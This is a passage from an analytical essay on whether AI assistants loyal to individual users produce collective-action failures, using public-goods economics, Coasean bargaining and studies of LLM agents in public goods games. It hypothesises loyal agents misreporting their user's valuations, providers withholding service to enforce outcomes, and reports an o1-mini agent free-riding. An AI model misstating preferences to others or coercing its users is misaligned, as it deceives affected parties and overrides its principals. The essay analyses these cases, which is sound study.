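*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) says that for a purely user-aligned assistant, "defection may appear to be the rational course of action". It also gives a reason why assistants could make matters worse than the proof suggests. They would give many users a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that normally restrain people. For example, someone who watches a neighbourhood fireworks show from the street without a ticket may feel a little ashamed, but software that plans her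 evening would not.

This is plausible, but the chapter offers little evidence for it. One of its examples is online content that polarises people because its designers wanted engagement rather than well-being. That content fails its users, so it doesn't show the harm of being too loyal to them. Ticket-buying software is a better example, since it serves resellers at the expense of other buyers.

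*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the most general claim, that "alignment does not compose". If aligned systems can form a misaligned group, alignment has to be established separately for the single system, the group and the society around it. Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, organisations of agents built from models trained on the same ethical principles met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so the failures might come from flaws in the agents rather than from the way they combine. The proof avoids this weakness by assuming perfect alignment from the start.

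But "does not compose" is too strong as a general rule. According to the first welfare theorem in economics, competitive markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, provided that the market prices everything that matters to people. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies in which AI makes decisions on people's behalf. This version also requires the economy to account for any gap between what the AI pursues and what is good for the person it acts for.

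Perfect individual alignment closes that gap, but it still fails in the example because nobody pays keepers for what they contribute to others. If each of the 1,000 people paid 0.05 for every keeper, a keeper would collect 49.95 from the others, and loyal assistants would advise everyone to keep the skill.

### Users who care about other people

The payoffs in the example cover only what each person gets for herself. Most people also care about others, and an assistant that serves a user's considered interests could take that into account. Let *w* be the weight she gives to another person's payoff relative to her own. Keeping the skill costs her 5.95 and gives the 999 others 0.05 each, so she keeps it if

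*w* × 49.95 > 5.95, or *w* > 0.119.

A weight of about 0.12 on other people's gains is therefore enough. Someone with this weight would give up 1 whenever doing so brought other people at least 8.4 in total. If everyone cares that much, their assistants recommend keeping the skill, and everyone keeps it and has 52.

If a keeper's total contribution stays at 50, the weight needed rises with the size of the group, from 0.01 in a crew of nine to 0.07 among 20 people and 0.11 among 100, but it never exceeds 0.12.

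Altruism changes the payoffs, and the proof then applies to the new payoffs. An assistant will not talk an altruist out of keeping her skill, but she would have kept it without one. The result depends on how many people care enough. If 300 of the 1,000 people have a weight above 0.12, they keep the skill and end up with 17 each, while the other 700 end up with 23.

Economists have doubted for decades that altruism can sustain a public good in a large group. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if people give only because they want more of the public good, the fraction who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. Each person has less reason to add to the good when others already supply much of it. The 1,000-person example avoids this because each keeper adds 0.05 however many others there are.

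With diminishing returns, altruism leaves too few people keeping the skill. Suppose the first keeper adds 100 across the society and each further keeper adds 0.1 less than the one before. Society gains on balance from each further keeper until about 940 people keep the skill. But if everyone has an altruism weight of 0.12, only about 500 will keep it, and with a weight of 0.05 nobody will. Banerjee's *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences* proves a similar result for a more general model. If everyone contributes, altruists supply less than a planner would choose. They can supply too much only when some people contribute nothing, because the rich then use the public good to help the poor.

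Andreoni concluded that the model was wrong, since it could not explain why so many people give to charity. In later work he added a private value that people get from giving. An engineer may likewise keep her skill because she takes pride in being good at her work, and if that pride is worth 5.95 to her, a loyal assistant should advise her to keep the skill.

Echazu and Nocetti (2015) argue in *Charitable giving* that even pure altruism explains more than economists had thought when donors care about many separate recipients, each of whom needs a fixed amount, such as one bed net. Some skills are similar, since a teacher's tenth apprentice benefits even if other teachers have apprentices. A pool of general knowledge is more like Andreoni's case.

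Altruism helps most when a fixed number of keepers is enough. In the version of the example with a threshold of 50, a self-interested person volunteers only if she has at least a 12 percent chance of being decisive, which is impossible if the others each volunteer at random with the same probability. If she also gives a weight of 0.12 to the gain of 50 for each of the 999 others, a 0.1 percent chance is enough. If everyone then volunteers with a probability of about 7 percent, there will be about 71 keepers on average, and the chance of having fewer than 50 is only about 0.3 percent. Nobody volunteering is still an equilibrium, though, because one altruist can't reach the threshold alone.

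A loyal assistant that thinks strategically might advise an altruistic user to promise little. If other people know that she will keep a skill whatever happens, they can rely on her and drop theirs. *Optimal altruism in public good provision* finds that a player almost always does best to act more selfishly than she really feels, because others cut back in response to her generosity. In a model by Kolstad, concern for others makes contributing worthwhile at a lower return, but it also tends to shrink the coalition that forms to supply the good.

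Loyalty to a user also doesn't settle which of her preferences the assistant should serve. Korinek and Balwit list instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment, and these can differ for the same person. Suppose an engineer's daily use of AI suggests that she gives others a weight of 0.02, but she says she cares deeply about the future of her profession, and after careful thought she would settle on 0.15. An assistant that learns from her behaviour would help her drop the skill, while one that serves her reflective view would not.

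Serving a user's "considered interests" suggests following her reflective view, but an assistant can't observe that view directly. It would sometimes have to refuse a request based on a guess about what she would want if she thought about it. Großmann adds that AI can shift the preferences that people later use to judge it. After ten years of offloading work to an assistant, an engineer may care less about competence than she once did.

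So altruism narrows the argument. It protects a skill if enough people give others' welfare a weight above the threshold for that skill, the skill's benefits do not run out quickly, and assistants act on what their users would want on reflection.

### Telling the user what her choice costs others

An honest assistant can change the minds of users who care enough about others but don't know how their choices affect them. It could tell the engineer that she will gain 5.95 by dropping her skill, while other people will lose 49.95. If she weights other people's losses at 0.2 of her own and had not considered them, this will change her mind. If she weights them at 0.05, it won't, and the assistant has no mistake left to correct.

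*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is more optimistic about honest advice. It argues that political leaders and heads of AI companies are unlikely to lose control if AI is aligned, because truthful assistants would warn them and they could then coordinate. That is reasonable for a few dozen people who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Countries, for example, can respond when one of them breaks an agreement. But few people notice when one engineer lets her skill lapse, and it would make no sense for the other 999 engineers to let theirs lapse in protest.

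Honest advice can also discourage people. If a skill needs 50 practitioners to survive and only 20 remain, a truthful assistant has to tell the next person that her effort alone would not save it.

People also may not want to hear about the long-term risks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which most people prefer AI that plays down these risks, even though truthful AI is available. In one experiment, giving people information did not change their demand for AI.

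Information may do more through politics than through private choices. A purely self-interested person who understands the example will drop the skill, but she will also vote for a rule that makes everyone keep it, because she would have 52 under the rule and 8 without it. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that judging social alignment requires knowing AI's effects, and suggest impact assessments like those for highways and airports. So honest assistants could build support for a rule, but without one, everyone below the altruism threshold still has reason to drop the skill.

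### One model for everybody

The proof treats each assistant as a separate decision-maker, but in practice one model may advise millions of people. A provider that has its model advise everyone to keep the skill is choosing for the whole society. If it serves all 1,000 people and wants the best for them, it would compare 52 with 8 and choose 52.

Advice alone would not work, because each user still gains 5.95 by ignoring it. The provider would have to withhold something. Suppose it supplies its benefit of 8 only to people who keep the skill. Anyone who drops the skill then gets only her share of the common benefit, which leaves her 2.05 worse off than if she had kept it, so everybody keeps it. Withholding the benefit in this way goes further than the refusals Russell had in mind, which were for the user's own good.

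The policy is aligned with the users as a group rather than with each user separately. Every user would vote for it, because each is 44 better off if it applies to everyone. But each would also like an exemption, which would leave her another 5.95 better off, and an assistant that served only her would grant it. Korinek and Balwit describe alignment with a group as a form of social alignment, and they warn that someone who acts for others' benefit but misjudges what they want becomes a dictator. Keeping a skill is harder for some users than for others, so a provider that decided which skills its users must keep could easily misjudge what they want.

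The conflict disappears when exactly fifty keepers are needed. A provider could pick fifty users, advise them to keep the skill, and tell the other 950 that they don't need to. As long as each of the fifty expects the rest to follow the advice, no user could do better by ignoring it. The model then stays loyal to every user while moving the society from one equilibrium to a better one.

The solution is fragile, however. If each chosen keeper has a 5 percent chance of lapsing, for example through illness, the provider should choose a few more than 50. But with 55 or more, each keeper is so unlikely to make the difference that she gains by quitting. With 54, there is still a 13 percent chance that fewer than 50 remain. Choosing 57 would cut that chance below 1 percent, but the provider would have to ask keepers to act against their own interests or compensate them.

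The "price of anarchy" is what a group loses because its members each pursue their own objectives. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses a thought experiment to explore how far algorithms should go beyond choosing content, and dictate behaviour, to recover that loss. In the fifty-keeper case the algorithm only has to make suggestions, but in the example where every keeper adds the same benefit, it has to withhold help.

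Competition makes withholding much harder. If a rival offers its 8 to everyone, each user gains 5.95 by switching to it and dropping the skill. The rival only has to be more loyal to the individual user, without being deceptive or addictive. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the providers' goals, a user who chooses among competing AI systems gets an outcome close to the best for her. But the result doesn't cover other people, and a provider that held back on their behalf would lose users to its rivals.

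A provider's market share matters too. Suppose users cannot switch providers. If a provider makes its users keep the skill, each of them loses 6 and gains 0.05 for every user the provider has, so they gain overall if it serves more than 12 percent of the society. With eight providers of equal size, each would therefore benefit its users by keeping this policy even if no other provider did, but with nine, none would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their models, which would be far too many for the policy to benefit each provider's users.

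Users can usually switch, so even a provider with half the market would lose them to a rival with no such policy. Gabriel and colleagues see the same difficulty, and write that a regulator or an agreement among developers would have to impose such constraints, with penalties, so that no provider could gain an advantage by defecting on its users' behalf. This approach works best where the desired behaviour is clear enough to write into law, such as paying for goods in a shop. A rule about which skills people should keep, and how well, would be much harder to write.

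The argument fails if a single provider adopts a policy for all users, or if a common rule binds all the providers, but for most skills the assistant would then no longer be loyal to each user. In a competitive market without such a rule, providers face the same collective action problem as their users, and the argument holds.

### AI that replaces the public benefit too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether the loss is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could make better decisions and give people more effective control over their situation. On this view, not handing over control could be a grave mistake.

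If the same is true of skills, the collective harm disappears, because the proof shows only that people will drop the skill, not that they will regret it. In the example, the harm disappears only once AI has taken over 44 of the 50 that each person who keeps the skill contributes to society. If AI took over half, everyone would have 8 + 25 = 33 after dropping the skill, 19 less than the 52 they would have if everyone kept it.

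For some skills this may already be realistic. Few people would miss the public benefit of neat handwriting or mental long division. But the reply depends on AI that is socially aligned, or on a provider that shares what its model learns from all its users. An assistant loyal to one user provides the 8 because the user wants it, and it has no similar reason to provide the rest. If an engineer's assistant finds a rare fault in a standard design, writing it up for others takes effort and helps her competitors. An assistant that served only her might well keep the discovery private, just as she might have.

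AI can't easily replace a reserve of people who can manage without it. A second, independent AI system could serve as a backup only if the two are unlikely to fail at the same time. Somebody also has to judge whether the AI is as good as it seems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports letting AI replace people once there is strong evidence of "deep alignment", but people who lose the competence to assess that evidence will have to rely on AI to do it.

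The notes also suggest that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, with the help of powerful AI. That is sensible if the loss is visible and easy to reverse. But in the models of shared knowledge, the first users gain and the decline comes later. Gabriel and colleagues point out that cooperation can have tipping points, where a small change moves a society into a worse equilibrium and only a larger change in the opposite direction brings it back. A skill could be similarly hard to recover after its last teachers have retired.

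The argument therefore fails for skills whose public benefit AI takes over almost completely, but it still holds for skills that people need in order to check AI or manage without it.

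## Whether personal AI agents could bargain their way to a solution

The proof about loyal assistants does not cover agents that can negotiate and make binding agreements. In the example of 1,000 people, a contract under which everyone keeps the skill would leave each person with 52 instead of 8. Everyone would still gain if drawing up and enforcing the contract used up 40 of each person's 52.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if a factory's smoke harms a neighbour by more than it would cost to stop, the two can strike a deal that leaves both better off, whichever of them has the law on their side. The obstacle to such deals is transaction costs, the expense of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

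### The hopeful case

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious argument that AI could remove these costs. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them. In one of his examples, the agent of a woman whose child has asthma quotes a high price for diesel lorries to enter her street. A delivery lorry's agent works out at once whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, all the residents' agents drop their prices.

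People can't negotiate over sums this small, so they live with either the fumes or a blanket ban on whatever produces them. Agents could settle millions of such cases a day. Escrowed payments and reputation systems would enforce most of the deals, and the courts would enforce the rest.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that because an agent's time costs little, it can run many negotiations at once and continue them for months. Agents also make it practical to use some schemes that economists designed long ago but few markets could use. For example, one well-known method of matching workers to employers requires each side to rank all its options. Hardly anyone will rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do it from a few paragraphs about what its user wants.

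Agents could also make promises that people cannot. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British government funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), proposes using cryptography and secure hardware so that agents that don't trust each other can still make contracts. An agent could verifiably bind itself to a future action, or let another agent read its code and simulate what it will do. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from one of the programme's early projects, studied whether agents can design, negotiate and follow such agreements without human help.

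With these tools, a contract to keep a skill looks feasible. Each of the 1,000 people would hand over a deposit of 6 and get it back only by passing regular tests. Someone who dropped the skill would gain 5.95 but lose the deposit of 6, so nobody who signed would drop it.

### Deals with many beneficiaries

The three texts contain little about public goods that benefit large numbers of people. Krier treats his own unwillingness to fund a local park as a problem of transaction costs. He expects agents to start with office thermostats and household chores and eventually fund national public goods. His main example of mass cooperation is a factory that wants to raise its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition, name a price, and so "solve the collective action problem instantly".

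But those residents are selling their consent, which the factory needs. Nobody owns her neighbours' skills, so people can drop a skill without asking for anyone's consent. Krier accepts that a society has to choose who holds which rights before bargaining starts. He also writes that bargaining works whichever way the rights are assigned, and that the choice mainly affects who ends up richer.

When many people benefit from a skill, the outcome can depend on whether someone who drops it must compensate those who lose by it. If one person in a group of 1,000 must do so, dropping the skill would save her 5.95 and cost her 49.95 in compensation, so she keeps it. If she is free to drop it, as people in most occupations are, the other 999 would together gain 49.95 if she kept it, far more than the 5.95 she would ask for. But each of them would gain only 0.05 and would rather free-ride on the others'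 payments.

Shahidi and colleagues rely on Coase's earlier essay, from 1937, which explains why firms exist, and they do not discuss public goods. They warn that people may end up worse off even when each of them is right to use an agent. For example, when AI lets job applicants send tailored letters with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate.

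ARIA borrows its example of pricing an externality from Krier's lorry. The first version of ARIA's plan, from November 2025, did not mention public goods either, and it listed commitment devices, which make promises binding, among the things ARIA did not expect to fund. The 2026 version drops that list and counts credible commitments among agents' special advantages.

Agents could help without any contract if the only difficulty were deciding who does what. Krier points out that they can act on shared signals, as drivers do at traffic lights. Like a provider's advice, a signal is enough when only fifty keepers are needed, but not when every keeper adds the same 0.05. In that case people would have to sign a binding contract.

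### Who would sign

When people sign a contract to keep the skill, those who stay out still benefit. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argue that economists had overlooked the decision whether to take part. They divide bargaining into two stages, and each person makes this decision in the first. Coase's reasoning covers only the second stage, in which the participants bargain without friction and do whatever is best for them as a group.

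In the example, suppose that signatories must keep the skill and that nobody else is bound. With *s* signatories, each has 2 + 0.05*s*. If they cancel the contract, each has 8, so the contract leaves them better off only if there are more than 120 of them. A group of exactly 120 gains nothing, and the calculation assumes that it cancels.

- In a group of 121, each signatory has 8.05. If one leaves, the other 120 dissolve the contract and she has 8, so she stays.
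- In a group of 122, each has 8.10. If one leaves, the other 121 carry on and she has 14.05, so she leaves.

Larger groups shrink in the same way until they reach the stable size of 121. Each member then has 8.05, and each of the 879 people outside has 14.05. Each keeper adds a net 44 to the society's total, so the contract adds 5,324 (121 × 44) out of a possible 44,000, or about 12 percent. If a group of 120 carried on instead of dissolving, the stable size would be 120 and the share would hardly change.

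Even this modest result requires someone to pick the 121 signers, because everyone would rather stay out of the group. A person who signs gains 0.05 if exactly 120 others sign and loses 5.95 if more do. If everyone signs independently with the same probability, that probability settles at about 0.1 percent. On average about one person signs, so a group of 121 practically never forms.

Payments between people can raise the total without making it easier to find volunteers. Suppose signatories may also pay outsiders to keep the skill. Each extra keeper is worth 6 to a group of 120, and an outsider asks for 5.95, so the group would pay all 880 outsiders. If the 120 also keep the skill themselves, on which they break even as a group, the society captures the whole gain. But each of the 120 pays almost 44 and has about 8.37 left, while each outsider ends up with 57.95. Dixit and Olson likewise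 find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

They also find that the efficient outcomes disappear once taking part costs people even a little. The same happens to the group of 121 if every signatory has to pay 0.06 for a test of her skill before the group decides whether to go ahead. She can gain only 0.05, so nobody signs. Cheap agents would help, but they would have to be very cheap, and testing what a person can do without AI probably takes some of that person's time.

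### What people keep to themselves

So far everyone's costs and benefits have been the same and publicly known. In reality people differ in how much they value a skill, and each person knows how much she values it better than anyone else does. Suppose that maintaining a pool of experts costs 6 per person. Half the people value it at 10 and half at 4, so the average value is 7 and the pool is worth having.

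Anyone who values having the experts at 4 will refuse to pay more than 4. Someone who values it at 10 can also pay 4 by claiming to value it at 4. In a group of two, this is risky because the false claim may well stop the plan. Among 1,000 people, one claim hardly changes whether the plan goes ahead, so everyone reports 4. The fund collects 4,000 when it needs 6,000, and the society goes without the experts.

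George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). They assumed that joining is voluntary, that the plan must pay for itself, and that the cost per person stays the same as the group grows. Under these conditions, the chance of success falls towards zero as the group gets larger. This holds for any bargaining procedure, however easy to run or well designed, and even if everyone knows that the plan is worth its cost.

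Krier proposes a procedure meant to encourage honesty. When a developer needs the agreement of a whole neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software uses these figures to set one price for everyone. A homeowner who overstates her minimum therefore risks losing the deal and usually gains nothing.

Paying everyone the same price can also prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose 100 homeowners have minimums of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000, for a total of $5.05 million. If everyone has to agree and everyone receives the same amount, the price must be $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. A developer willing to pay $7 million would walk away, even though that is enough to pay every homeowner more than their minimum. Imposing a lower common price would force some homeowners to sell for less than their minimum.

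Krier also suggests that people who habitually name extreme prices should lose voting weight or pay a fee in proportion to the price they claim, and that a coalition that blocks a project should compensate those who lose by it. These safeguards could work, but a person who plans to hold out would not volunteer for them, so some authority would have to impose them.

Better agents might make preferences harder to hide. An agent that has watched its user for years probably knows roughly what she would pay, and cryptography could let it prove that its report is accurate. But Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over what their agents know about them, so nobody could require such a proof. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information when that gets their users a better price. In the experts example, an agent loyal to someone who values the pool at 10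 would report 4.

The theorem assumes that the total cost grows with the population, which is an important limit. Keeping fifty people able to run the waterworks by hand might cost the same in a town of 1,000 as in a town of 10,000. The cost per resident of such a reserve falls as the town grows, so voluntary funding has a better chance.

### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

One answer to the participation problem is an assurance contract, which binds the people who sign only if enough of them do. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, taking no money unless a project reaches its target. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) analyses a game in which people offer money towards a public good and get it back if the total falls short. Once unreasonable strategies are ruled out, the good is provided whenever it is worth its cost. This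 result assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else.

Suppose the contract to keep the skill binds only if all 1,000 people sign. If one person refuses, the contract fails and she ends up with 8 instead of 52. Signing can't hurt her, because the contract has no effect if someone else refuses, so a loyal agent would advise her to sign.

The first difficulty is that a single missing signature voids the contract. If each person has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign, through illness, stubbornness or a missed message, the chance that all 1,000 sign is about 0.004 percent. The contract could allow for some absentees, but then people may expect it to bind without them, in which case each gains 5.95 by staying out. It can allow at most 11 absentees before people do better by not signing, and with that allowance it binds about 70 percent of the time.

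Alexander Tabarrok's *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) adds a bonus, which a promoter pays to everyone who signed if the contract fails. When the contract needs everyone to sign, each person then does better by signing, whatever the others do. If they all see this, the promoter never has to pay, though he sometimes does when there are absentees. The table shows how large the bonus would have to be in the example.

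| Absentees allowed | Chance that the contract binds | Bonus needed if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01% | none |
| 11 | 70% | none |
| 13 | 87% | 12 |
| 15 | 95% | 84 |

A bonus of 84 would not work in practice. If the contract failed, the promoter would owe more than 80,000, but the whole society has only 52,000 when everyone keeps the skill. Signatories would also prefer failure, because each would then have 92 instead of about 51, and a few friends could make the contract fail by not signing.

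Renegotiation is a deeper problem. Suppose the contract needs all 1,000 people and one refuses. The contract lapses, but the other 999 still want an agreement among themselves, which would give each of them 51.95 and the person who refused 57.95. Anyone who expects this will refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller group down to 121 people. The contract therefore works only if its signatories can promise never to sign a new one without the holdout.

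People are bad at keeping such promises, so an agent's ability to bind itself could matter. But the promise must also bind the users, who could otherwise switch off their agents and sign a second contract through different ones. An agent loyal to its user would also have reason to break the promise once the first contract had failed.

Assurance contracts look much better for raising a small sum of money. When fifty keepers are enough, the society needs about 300 to compensate them. Suppose each person pledges 0.31, and the pledges bind once 982 people have signed. Each person gains 50 from having the keepers, so a pledge can be worth making even if the chance of being decisive is below 1 percent. With the same 1 percent of absentees, the fund succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

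This result also assumes that people value the keepers equally. If many people doubted that the AI would ever fail, they would not pledge, and the rest might fall short of 982.

### Language models in public goods games

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in collective action problems. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven large language model agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents share one pool, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

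The agents also chose between two groups. In one, they received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away. If members spent nothing on either, each would earn 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
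|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first two models are conventional, and the others are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't increase cooperation and may undermine it. In the human experiment they based the game on, people contributed 18.3 tokens. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the models mostly rewarded.

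The evidence for the main claim is mixed. The conventional and reasoning models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Within o3-mini, the average contribution rose with more reasoning, although the figure for high effort comes from a single run. In that run, the agents contributed more than at lower effort, but enforcement left them with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone.

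It is also unclear what counts as failure here, because the prompts gave the agents no goal and nobody to work for. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Contributing nothing hurts the group, but an agent loyal to a self-interested user should reason this way when nobody can punish it.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a situation closer to that of users with assistants in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three small commercial models to devise strategies for a user who was either selfish or concerned for the group, and then to write each strategy as a program. They could run the resulting 9,216 programs in groups of up to 256.

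They used three games. The first was a public goods game in which contributions double. The second was a collective-risk game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, much as with the fifty keepers. The third involved a resource that regrows, such as a forest.

In their main simulation, 512 users each start with a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. They play, compare results and tend to copy users who did better. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

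| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

This is Olson's group-size effect again. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what they put in when the group has four members, and about 3 percent when it has 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup, so sometimes one consists entirely of cooperators and does visibly well, and other users copy it.

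A result from Willis and colleagues fits the earlier argument that a more faithful assistant can do harm. When asked for selfish strategies, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote more cooperative ones than the other models did, and groups using only those strategies still did well in the public goods game. GPT-5.4 Mini followed the instruction more closely, and its selfish groups came close to the worst possible result. But when users copied whoever earned more, Gemini lost users even though its strategies were better for the group. In groups of 64, 65 percent of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies and 16 percent with selfish Gemini ones.

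The collective-risk game shows a different failure. Groups did best when about half the strategies were collective. Above that share, too many agents contributed because they had no way to divide up the work. Agents that could talk to each other might solve this easily.

Neither study tests whether agents could bargain their way to a solution, because the agents could not negotiate or sign contracts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues allowed rewards and punishments but no communication, and the programs in the other study saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round. The studies come closer to testing what assistants do when they cannot make binding commitments, and the results mostly agree with the theory.

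The studies also can't show how agents would behave for real people, because no person gained or lost anything in them. The users in the larger study are simulated, respond only to payoffs and switch models freely, while real users may be more attached to a product or care more about others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their study in early 2025, and Willis and colleagues used small models at a low reasoning setting to save money, so we can't infer much from either result about what the strongest current systems would do.

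### Firms and states have agents too

In the hopeful case, every person has an agent, but companies and governments will have agents too. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a follow-up essay to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could leave individuals weaker than they are now.

Its first argument is that AI could widen the gap in the quality of thinking each side can buy. Today a person who sues a large company faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and she can sometimes outsmart them. The essay expects her to lose if her cheap agent faces a company's much more powerful one, but it presents this as a guess. It notes that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining, and that its author's research group had to stop most of its experiments on the question for lack of money.

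The second argument would hold even if all the agents were equally capable. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue one goal, while the agents of 1,000 individuals serve 1,000 different goals and so face a collective action problem that the company's agents don't. The essay still favours personal agents, because people would be worse off if only companies and states had agents. It concludes that people also need a state whose purpose is to strengthen its citizens.

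Krier partly answers the first argument. He expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for computing power until then. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend more on it when the stakes are higher. But they expect diminishing returns, which would limit the advantage a rich opponent could buy.

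In reply to the essay, one reader proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful agent, and that these agents debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. Another argued that agents with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not keep their advantage. The first proposal relies on the state to ban more powerful private agents. The second assumes the point in dispute, that the agents share values. Agents loyal to different people share values only as far as those people do.

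For skills, the imbalance matters most if someone profits when people give them up. Suppose a company sells the AI that replaces the skill, and 121 people have signed a contract to keep it. Each gains only 0.05 from the contract, so the company can offer one of them 0.06 to leave. Her loyal agent advises her to accept, the other 120 dissolve the contract, and the company gains 121 customers. The 879 people outside the contract lose 6.05 each, more than 5,300 in all. Together they could easily outbid the company, but each would prefer that someone else paid.

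## Controlled experiments on skill loss and on demand for AI

The argument so far holds only if handing a task to AI lowers what a person can do without it, and if people who see the harm carry on anyway while wishing that everyone would stop. Researchers have tested the effect on skill mostly with students and programmers, and the behaviour with parents of teenagers.

### Students who practise with AI

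*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used an AI tutor that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. They also did better during practice, and on the exam they did little or no worse than students without AI.

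The journal has since published a correction to the paper. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which cites the correction, puts the loss from unrestricted access at 0.19 standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

Their own trial, at Middlebury College in the United States, found a gain from access to AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half of them could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students got about 63 percent of the questions right, against 56 percent for the others. A week later the scores were about 55 and 50 percent. Both gaps come to 0.27 standard deviations. Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because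 students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of that gain.

Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, tried to run a trial under ordinary exam pressure in an operations research course at Corvinus University of Budapest. They randomly allowed about half the students to use AI in class and in exams, while the rest worked offline. To keep grades fair, they raised the score of everyone in the lower-scoring group by the difference between the two groups' averages. Students complained to the university, then to the press, and one went to the State Secretary for Higher Education, who sided with the students. Shortly before the final exam, the university merged the groups and let everyone use AI.

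The main measure, a paper test of 50 true-or-false statements that everyone took without AI, was still usable. The AI group got 30.1 right on average and the offline group 27.7, the reverse of what was predicted. If the groups were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 90 trials. Guessing alone gives 25 on average, so the scores suggest that students in the AI group knew about ten answers and those in the offline group about five.

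Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled use of AI cut knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points. But that figure comes from a comparison with earlier years, which had different students and exams. The paper test also counted for only 10 of the 100 points in the course, so students had little reason to prepare for it. The students had clearly learned very little, but the trial doesn't show how much of that was due to AI.

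### Programmers and other professionals

Trials with programmers mostly find a loss of skill. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote code with AI and 26 without it. The AI group scored 0.89 out of 1 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for the other group, and finished one task in about half the time. The group without AI did better on a quiz about the material, both straight after the session and later. In that group, 85 percent could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, against 48 percent of the AI group. The recall result is weaker evidence of skill loss than it looks, because someone who forgets a line of code may still be able to write it again.

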